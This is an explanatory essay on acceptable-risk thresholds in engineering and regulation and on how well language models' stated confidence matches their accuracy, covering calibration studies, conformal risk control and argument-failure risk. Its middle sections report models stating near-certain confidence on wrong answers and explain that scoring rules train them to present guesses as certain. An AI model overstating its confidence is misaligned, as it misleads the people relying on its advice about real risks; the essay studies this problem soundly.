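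The two limits for level 4 are nearly the same for a valve that has to shut once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year is about 1 in 88 million per hour. If the valve had to shut every hour, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per demand would allow nearly one failure a year.

Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. *RG 1.174*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC would not normally consider a plant owner's proposed change if it added more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year to the chance of core damage. It made these boundaries "intentionally blurry", partly because the calculations behind them are approximate. Countries also use different figures.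 Zamalloa-Chion lists a core damage limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for France, Finland, Canada and Russia, a tenth of the American figure.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, first considers the risk to each person. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE regards a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that whoever creates it must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A factory owner therefore has to put up a guard rail that costs slightly more than the injuries it would prevent. Above the limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires action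 "almost irrespective of cost".

For major industrial sites, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies to the chance that a site has such an accident, so it is not directly comparable to the 1 in 10,000 limit for members of the public, which applies to a particular neighbour's chance of dying.

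| Field | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
| IEC 61508, level 4, rarely needed | Failure to act when needed | 1 in 10,000 | Demand |
| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous | Dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| Britain, member of the public | Death of that person | 1 in 10,000 | Year |
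| Britain, major industrial site | Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Year |

Three of these limits are 1 in 10,000, and no two of the three mean the same thing.

### From a yearly limit to a single recommendation

To apply a yearly limit to an AI adviser, one has to convert it into a limit per recommendation. Let A be the highest acceptable chance of the harm per year, n the number of recommendations that people act on in a year, and h the chance that a wrong one leads to the harm. If each recommendation has a chance p of being wrong, the expected number of disasters per year is n × p × h. Keeping this below A requires:

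p < A/(n × h)

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant ask an AI adviser whether they can safely keep running after an alarm, and they act on 2,000 of its recommendations a year. Wrong advice kills 50 or more people only if the plant's other safeguards also fail, which has a chance of 1 in 100. HSE's limit for such an accident is 1 in 5,000 per year, but that has to cover everything that could go wrong on the site. The managers decide to let the adviser use up a tenth of it, or 1 in 50,000. The limit per recommendation is then:

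(1/50,000)/(2,000 × 1/100) = 1/1,000,000

The adviser may give dangerously wrong advice at most once in a million recommendations. This limit holds even if its errors cluster, since clustering doesn't raise the chance of at least one accident.

The least reliable number here is h. If the same model also runs the plant's alarms, whatever caused the bad advice may also keep the alarm from sounding. In the worst case h is 1, and the limit drops to one in 100 million. The limit also depends on the managers' choice of a tenth, and a plant with many other hazards may have less of its risk budget to spare.

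Even for ordinary equipment, such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The 61508 Association gives the example of a system that protects a pipeline from excess pressure. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. For the same equipment, assuming that more faults strike several parts at once brings this to one in 717, and allowing for routine tests that miss some faults brings it to one in 295. It is easy to calculate that an AI adviser must be wrong less than once in a million times, but much harder to show that it meets this limit.

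### Limits for advanced AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should adopt limits like these. A risk threshold in this sense caps the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, it might forbid a model from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. Most companies that had set limits instead used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

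Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, since a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. A company that sets its capability thresholds without estimating risk may guard more heavily against cyberattacks than against something more dangerous. But estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable. They recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

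A company can work back from a risk to a capability with the same division used for the chemical plant. Suppose it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack. It expects ten groups a year to ask the model for help, and thinks that a group with a working recipe would carry out an attack one time in 100. The chance that the model gives any one group a working recipe must then be below (1/10,000)/(10 × 1/100), or 0.1%. The company would set its capability threshold at the level of skill in biology where it could no longer be confident of staying below that figure. All three inputs are guesses, so Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform the decision, not determine it.

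AI companies have mostly defined their limits without using probabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capability or by estimated risk. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then all used capabilities. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

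Laws have followed a similar pattern. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a rough guide to capability. The Act's 2025 code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk by what a model can do and makes numerical risk estimates optional. California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. HSE used almost the same number of people for industrial sites but, unlike the Californian law, attached a frequency to it, 1 in 5,000 per year.

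The main limits in force for advanced AI in 2026 were therefore based on capability, not the probability of harm. They mostly concerned what criminals could do with a model or what it might do by itself, so they were little help to someone deciding whether to act on its advice. Developers can also change the limits they set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

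### Should the limit be fixed?

The main argument for a fixed limit is that people choose it before they know which answer would suit them. A company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold set in advance can prevent this, but concede that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

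The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made nuclear plant owners calculate their own accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and called the results "overly optimistic". The NRC now endorses an industry standard for these calculations. Zamalloa-Chion has the same worry about AI, and does not want "clever arguments from AI labs" that the chance of doom is one in ten billion, or regulations that reward fake low probabilities. A fixed limit is much more useful if someone with no stake in the result checks the estimate.

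The main argument against a fixed limit is that it ignores benefits and the risk of doing nothing. Suppose a hospital's patients each have a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying because its staff miss an emergency, and an AI adviser would cut this to 1 in 4,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the adviser and leave the patients with twice the risk. The hospital can avoid this mistake by also applying the limit to working without the adviser. If both options exceed the limit, the hospital should take the safer one and keep looking for something better.

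HSE notes that fixed limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, and so towards safety measures that cost far too much, but that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. It therefore combines the two, setting a ceiling on risk and comparing costs and benefits below it. For an AI adviser, this would mean refusing advice whose chance of ruin is above the ceiling and using the expected-loss rule for the rest.

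When the possible loss is vast, averaging becomes what philosophers call fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous outcomes can override everything else. Suppose human extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it then has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so someone who goes by averages should let 9,000 people die for certain to avoid it. Nobody can show that an ordinary action has a smaller chance than that of causing extinction. Inaction doesn't solve the problem, because ignoring an AI adviser's warning about a new virus might also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in extinction. The choice would then depend on which of two made-up numbers was larger.

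Some defenders of averaging accept the conclusion and blame the made-up numbers. Others cap how much any loss can count, which means treating additional deaths beyond some point as if they hardly mattered. HSE instead says that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would forbid nearly everything, since almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster.

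A simpler remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. This excludes most far-fetched scenarios, but it fails under repetition, as the trading firm did. If a billion people each ignore an independent one-in-a-billion chance of setting off the same catastrophe, at least one of them will probably set it off. The cutoff has to apply to the total risk from everyone who acts on the advice, just as Concorde's certifiers set a total for the whole aircraft before dividing it among the parts.

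## Does an AI system's stated confidence match how often it is right?

An error threshold is only useful to someone who knows p, the chance that the advice is wrong. The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the adviser how sure it is and subtract the answer from 100%. With today's language models, this gives a rough guide at best. Most models are right more often when they state higher confidence, but on average they overstate it, especially on hard questions. Nobody has measured how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy finely enough to tell a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance.

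### Where the number comes from

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, told four models to answer each question and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A model writes this number the same way it writes the rest of its reply, so the number need not match how often the model is right.

Another method looks at the model's internal scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token that could come next. If the question has four options, one can take the scores s for the letters A to D at the point where the model answers, and turn them into probabilities:

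P(A) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D)

Companies don't always give users these scores. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails* (2026). The scores can also mislead. If a model reasons in writing and concludes that "the answer should be C", it is then almost certain to write C as its answer, so C gets a high score however bad the reasoning was. When advice comes in sentences, the model may split its probability among many ways of saying the same thing.

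The last method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This is much better at exposing guesses than at exposing a mistake that the model makes every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, so anyone who compared the answers would have known that it was guessing. When the model was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts and never gave the correct answer, 1.

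These methods can give very different numbers. In one test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, the small model Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%. For three other models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better. Of the three methods, stated confidence is the only one an ordinary user can get from a single reply, so most of the evidence below concerns it.

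### How to score calibration

The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and ignore its sign. Then average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |share right in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

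where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is a reasonable way to compare models, but it hides the errors that matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 99.9% confidence and 99.0% of them are right. Its ECE is only 0.009, which would be an excellent result in a published comparison. But a user who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 errors, and there are 100. If she could accept at most a 0.1% chance of error, she would act on every answer at ten times that risk.

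By comparison, a model that states 88% confidence and is right 79% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.09, which is ten times worse. But it makes 21 errors per hundred answers where its confidence implied 12, less than twice as many. For someone facing a catastrophic loss, the ratio of actual to implied errors is more informative than the difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have a stated confidence of 99% and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 91% and are right 99% of the time. The average confidence and the share right are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the answers with the higher stated confidence are wrong nine times as often as the others.

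The other common score, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Unlike the ECE, it improves when a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. But it is even less sensitive than the ECE when confidence is near 100%. The 10,000 answers above get a Brier score of 0.00998, and would have got 0.00990 if the model had stated its actual accuracy of 99.0%.

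### Eleven models and a life table

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan they had published in advance. The sets covered true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, reading comprehension, ready-made answers (about half of them false) that the models had to assess as if they were their own, and a new test called LifeEval. Across all six sets, average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of answers were right.

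LifeEval asks a model to guess the age at which an American will die, given the person's sex and an age that he or she has already reached. The model must also state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers didn't have to wait for anyone to die, because official life tables give the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age k and the allowed distance is r years, the true probability of success is:

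Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age for someone who reaches it. For a man who has reached 25, a guess of 78 with a 5-year allowance succeeds if he dies at any age from 73 to 83.

The test compares confidence with a probability instead of a single right or wrong result, which removes most of the effect of luck. It also lets researchers make a question harder by shrinking the allowance while everything else stays the same. With an allowance of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. With an allowance of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their true chance of success was 92.0%.

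Psychologists had found the same pattern in people by the 1970s. They call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. The effect can arise without vanity. Suppose an adviser states 80% confidence in every answer, and is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. It is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones. Any adviser whose confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy as questions get harder will show a milder version of the effect.

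This is close to the worst pattern possible for someone who relies on advice, because stated confidence is most inflated on hard questions, where she most needs a warning. Underconfidence can also mislead users. On the reading questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 97.7% of the time but stated 75.6% confidence, so a user willing to accept a 10% chance of error would have rejected answers that were reliable enough for her.

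Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. On LifeEval the two groups' guesses were almost equally good, but the reasoning models knew much better how good their guesses were:

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
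| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, barely fell as the questions got harder. The last row of the table also matters because a confidence rounded to 95% or 100%, like the phrase "almost certain", is too coarse for the woman on a blood thinner to use.

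Some of the reasoning models may have done well by recalling the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for this, and it found strong signs in about 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But it found them in only one of 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with an ECE of 0.040, so recall doesn't explain the whole difference.

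Reasoning also failed to help on some tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed the ready-made answers, its average confidence in them was 95.7%, but only 52.1% were true. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 got 4 of 86 wrong, although its average stated confidence of 99.7% implied only about a quarter of an error. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the puzzles was still fairly low, at 0.05.

### Newer models

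Those 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. The evidence on models from 2026 is more limited, but it suggests that the best have improved on average and that some are still far too confident when they state their highest confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about half the 0.141 of Claude Opus 4.5, although the two had similar accuracy (76.0% and 74.5%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.086, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, at 0.344. A human tester had the best ECE.

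An average like this is a poor guide to the most confident answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence in levels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same average error, between 0.12 and 0.13. At the highest confidence level, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus and 0.12 for Gemini. The paper concludes that for most of the models it tested, trusting only the most confident answers would be unsafe. GPT-5.2 was the best by a wide margin, but even its gap of 0.008 is eight times the blood-thinner patient's error threshold.

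*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions with either clean or buried evidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%. With clean evidence, it gave 123 answers at an average confidence of 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but 21 were wrong.

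The table below puts several of these results in terms of errors. Each study used different questions, so it can't rank the models.

| Model and study | Stated confidence | Share right | Errors implied per 100 | Actual errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, Michael and colleagues | 88% | 79% | 12 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Ghosh and Panday | 86.0% | 75.4% | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ghosh and Panday | 99.5% | 80.9% | 0.5 | 19 |
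| GPT-5, Tahermazandarani and colleagues | 80.9% | 82.8% | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean evidence, answers above 90% | 98.5% | 82.9% | 1.5 | 17 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol get about as many answers right as GPT-5 does, but a user who took their stated confidence literally would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 38 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 11 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ghosh and Panday argue that the weakest models are the most overconfident, as in the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that people with little skill overrate themselves. Their main example is the model Kimi K2, which stated 95.7% confidence but was right only 23.3% of the time. I would not put much weight on this example, because Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on one set of four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25%. A model that scores so far below chance has probably answered in a format that the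 scoring program parsed incorrectly.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stated 93.7% confidence on science questions and got 92.6% right, a nearly perfect match. On trivia questions without answer options, it stated 88.2% confidence and got 45.9% right. So it makes little sense to call a model "well calibrated" without saying on what kind of question.

### When the right answer is missing

Multiple-choice exam questions include the right answer among the options, but a patient may leave out the fact that determines the right advice. A good adviser would then become less confident or decline to answer.

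Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether stated confidence matches accuracy, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and five models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, but the models' confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8% under the strongest warning. They count this as a failure, but ignoring these warnings wasn't overconfidence, because the warnings were false. The questions were as complete as before, and the models got about as many right.

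The study's second test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose this between 15.6% and 38.2% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong option. The study counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's stated confidence was above 80%. GPT-5 made confident errors on 18.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 42.8% and Mistral-7B on 76.0%. The highest figure, 82.8% for a small Llama 3 model, can't be right as printed, because the study also reports that only 79.8% of that model's answers were wrong.

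GPT-5 picked a wrong option 80.8% of the time, more often than any other model, yet it made the fewest confident errors. Its average confidence fell to 69.1%. It kept answering when it should have declined, but its lower confidence was a partial warning that its answers might be wrong.

The wording of the new option may have caused some of these failures. A model can have enough information to work out the right diagnosis but find no option that matches it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used the clearer wording "None of the other answers is correct" and told four newer models that the answer might not be listed. They picked a wrong option in 25–41% of questions from the same exams and 6–18% of questions from American medical exams. The newer models, the clearer wording and the hint could each explain part of the improvement.

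In another test, more like a real consultation, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the model noticed the gap or gave a definite answer anyway. When GPT-5.5 graded the replies, it found unjustified definite answers in 6% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 14% of its own and 28% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. GPT-5.5's rate of such answers rose to 30% when models from the other companies graded it.

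Two independent clinicians were stricter still. On a sample of 50 replies, they found 52% and 70% appropriate, while GPT-5.5 found 84% appropriate. Part of the disagreement comes from the test's crude method of cutting messages in half, which left 14 of the 33 shortened messages in the sample still answerable. The replies also gave no numerical confidence, so the test measures how definite they sounded. The results nevertheless suggest that the models of 2026 still sometimes answer confidently without the facts they need, and that a lenient grader will miss many of these cases.

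### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts follow a pattern it can learn, but birthdays don't, and a birthday that appears only once in the text is hard to tell from an invented one. The paper proves that, for facts like these, the model's error rate after this stage should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well, and it doesn't cover later training, which can teach a model to say "I don't know".

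In practice, later training tends to have the opposite effect because of how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. The paper looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests will train it to state guesses as if it were sure of them.

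Users may add to the problem. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer confident replies, training a model on their ratings will teach it to sound confident. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that kind of training and noticeably less so afterwards.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the confidence target t described earlier. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%.

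Tests have long penalized wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question, and in doing so in the popular tests that developers already compete on. When the confidence target is stated, one model can score best at every target by adjusting how often it answers, whereas with an unstated target, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often would each win on some tests. A tester can then check whether a model answers only when it is confident enough, without asking it for a probability, by seeing whether fewer than 10% of its answers are wrong when the target is 90%, and likewise for other targets.

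This scoring scheme works poorly when an error could be catastrophic. A confidence target of 99.9% requires a penalty of 999 points per wrong answer, which cancels the points from 999 right ones. On a test with 1,000 questions, the score would depend almost entirely on whether the model made no errors, one or two. At a given target, the scheme also penalizes all errors equally, so a model loses as many points for a wrong birthday as for a fatal dose. The scheme is a good way to discourage everyday bluffing, but models have so far followed such targets only loosely, even after special training.

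### Holding back doubtful answers

A hospital doesn't have to wait for better models. It can set a cutoff and pass on only the answers whose stated confidence is above it, sending the rest to a doctor. Suppose it tests an adviser on 1,000 questions with known answers and gets these results:

| Cutoff | Answers passed on | Wrong | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |
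| 70% | 900 | 75 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 700 | 25 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |

A stricter cutoff lowers the error rate but gives the doctors more work. With a looser cutoff, the overall error rate can stay low even when many of the added answers are wrong. Lowering the cutoff from 90% to 70%, for example, raises the overall error rate only to 8.3%, although a quarter of the 200 extra answers are wrong.

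For screening out errors, calibration matters less than whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that stated 98% for every right answer and 97% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a cutoff of 97.5% would remove every error. Poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration. If the hospital learns that a model's answers are right only 82% of the time when it states 98% confidence, it can correct the number, but it still can't tell which 18 answers in 100 are wrong.

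Withholding GPT-5.6 Sol's less confident answers would do little to reduce its error rate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, when the evidence was buried, the model gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 22 were wrong. It gave five with 60% to 89% confidence, and four were wrong. Withholding those five would have lowered the error rate only from 21% to 19%. Ghosh and Panday found almost no correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy (0.011, where 1 is perfect), so a confidence cutoff would do little there either.

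Even when an adviser's stated confidence ranks its answers well overall, it may not distinguish right from wrong among the most confident ones. In the hospital's table, 4 of the 400 most confident answers are wrong. If the adviser stated 100% confidence for all 400, no cutoff could separate those 4 from the rest.

### Conformal risk control

The hospital chose its cutoffs by looking at one set of questions, so some of its success may be luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose a cutoff that comes with a guarantee, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. For an adviser that can hold back answers, it works like this:

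1. Collect n calibration cases, which are questions with known right answers like those the adviser will face.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. Here it is 1 if the adviser passes on a wrong answer, and 0 if the answer is right or the adviser holds it back.
3. Choose a target a, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. For each cutoff, add up the losses on the calibration cases, add 1, and divide by n + 1.
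5. Use the least strict cutoff for which the result is no more than a. If no cutoff qualifies, hold back everything.

With the hospital's 1,000 cases and a target of 5%, the sum of the losses plus 1 must be at most 5% of 1,001, which allows up to 49 errors. Of the cutoffs in the table, the hospital would choose 90%, which lets through 25 errors. A target of 1% allows only 9 errors, so the hospital would have to use the 99% cutoff.

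The extra 1 in the fourth step stands for the next patient. Her loss isn't known yet, so it is counted as 1, the maximum. Suppose her case is mixed in with the 1,000 others. If all 1,001 come from the same source, each is equally likely to be hers, so her expected loss is the average of all 1,001 losses. Counting her loss as 1 can only overstate that average, which can only make the cutoff stricter. A stricter cutoff never increases a loss, so her expected loss stays at or below the target.

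This argument requires that more caution never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the method can miss its target by almost any amount. The loss here therefore counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers passed on. A stricter cutoff can raise the error rate among the answers passed on if it happens to remove mostly right ones.

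A patient who has received an answer cares how often the answers given to patients are wrong. If an adviser gives patients only 40% of the answers it produces, and at most 1% of all the patients who ask receive a wrong one, up to 2.5% of the answers patients receive may be wrong.

The extra 1 also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. If the adviser makes no errors at all on them, the result in the fourth step is 1/(n + 1). This is at most a only if n is at least 1/a − 1:

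| Target for average loss | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with 9 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99,999 |

The hospital's 1,000 cases could support a target of 0.1% only if some cutoff let through no errors. Every cutoff in its table lets some through, so the hospital would have to hold back everything. A target of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 cases, each with an expert-checked answer. Much the same limit applies to ordinary tests that find no failures.

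Weighting errors by their severity doesn't avoid this problem. If the worst error does 100,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the hospital has to divide every loss by 100,000 to fit the scale from 0 to 1. To keep the average loss below the gain from a right answer, the hospital then needs a target of 1 in 100,000 and at least 99,999 cases without any loss.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a general way to make any valid rule of this kind less wasteful. The guarantee still assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that nobody changes the model between calibration and use. If a hospital's supplier updates the model after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds.

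### An average over similar cases

The guarantee applies to the average loss over both the random choice of calibration cases and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many hospitals each drew their own calibration cases, the average risk across all of them would meet the target, but a hospital that happened to draw easy cases would choose too loose a cutoff and exceed the target.

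Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this effect on images of growths in the gut. They set a target of missing at most 10% of a growth's area on average, and repeated the test with 1,000 random choices of calibration images. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, within the target, but its standard deviation across repeats was 1.14 percentage points, so many repeats went over 10%.

The guarantee also averages over patients. Suppose one patient in 10,000 takes a rare combination of drugs, and the adviser always gives those patients dangerous advice but is right for everyone else. Its average loss is exactly 0.01%, so it still meets a target of 0.01%. The calibration cases may not reveal the problem, since there is a 37% chance that 9,999 calibration cases include no such patient.

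A hospital that knows about such a group can calibrate for it separately, but it needs 9,999 cases from that group alone, which may not exist for a rare combination of drugs. The hospital also can't calibrate separately for a group that nobody has thought of.

Finally, the new case may not resemble the calibration cases. People often turn to an adviser because their situation is unusual, while calibration cases tend to be questions with settled answers. A cutoff based on Claude Haiku 4.5's excellent calibration on science questions would let through many errors on trivia. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some shifts of this kind, but the hospital has to know how the new mix of cases differs from the old one.

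So the woman on the blood thinner can't assume that a guarantee of 0.01% is her own risk. If she knows only that she is one of the people who ask this adviser about drugs, 0.01% is a sensible starting point for her risk of getting a wrong answer. But if she also has failing kidneys, and few of the calibration patients did, the guarantee is almost useless for estimating her risk. So is a stated confidence of 99.9% if the reasoning behind it didn't account for her kidneys.

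## How much risk does a stated probability leave out?

An AI adviser can calculate a risk without a single slip and still be far off, because the calculation left out something like a patient's failing kidneys. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be a disaster and A the event that the argument about its risk is sound. The adviser reports P(X|A), the chance of X if the argument is sound. The person deciding needs P(X), and by the rules of probability:

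P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The second term is the risk from argument failure, which the stated figure omits. Suppose an AI adviser analyses a new procedure at a chemical plant and puts the chance of an explosion at one in a million. The managers think there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

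That is eleven times the stated figure. If the plant did explode, there would be a 91% chance that the analysis had been unsound.

With the same doubts about the analysis, the stated figure matters less and less as it gets smaller:

| Stated risk | Total risk, per million | Total as a multiple of stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 109 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 2 |
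| 1 in a million | 11 | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 10,000 |

An adviser that called an explosion impossible would still leave the managers with a risk of 10 in a million.

For a single decision, only the average risk across the two cases matters, although the analysis is either sound or not. If an explosion causes a loss of L, the expected loss is 0.99 × L/1,000,000 + 0.01 × L/1,000, about the same as if the managers knew that the risk was 11 in a million. If they accept at most 5 in a million, they should refuse, even though they are 99% sure that the risk is below their limit. The difference between the cases does affect whether they should check first, because a review that could establish whether the analysis was sound would probably let them go ahead.

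### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (the general science), its model (how someone applies that science to the case) and its calculations. The argument is sound if all three are good enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is good enough for an asteroid's path, for example, but not for electrons in an atom. If T, M and C are the events that the theory, model and calculations are adequate, and slips in calculation are independent of the other two, then:

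P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each of these is 99%, P(A) is about 97%.

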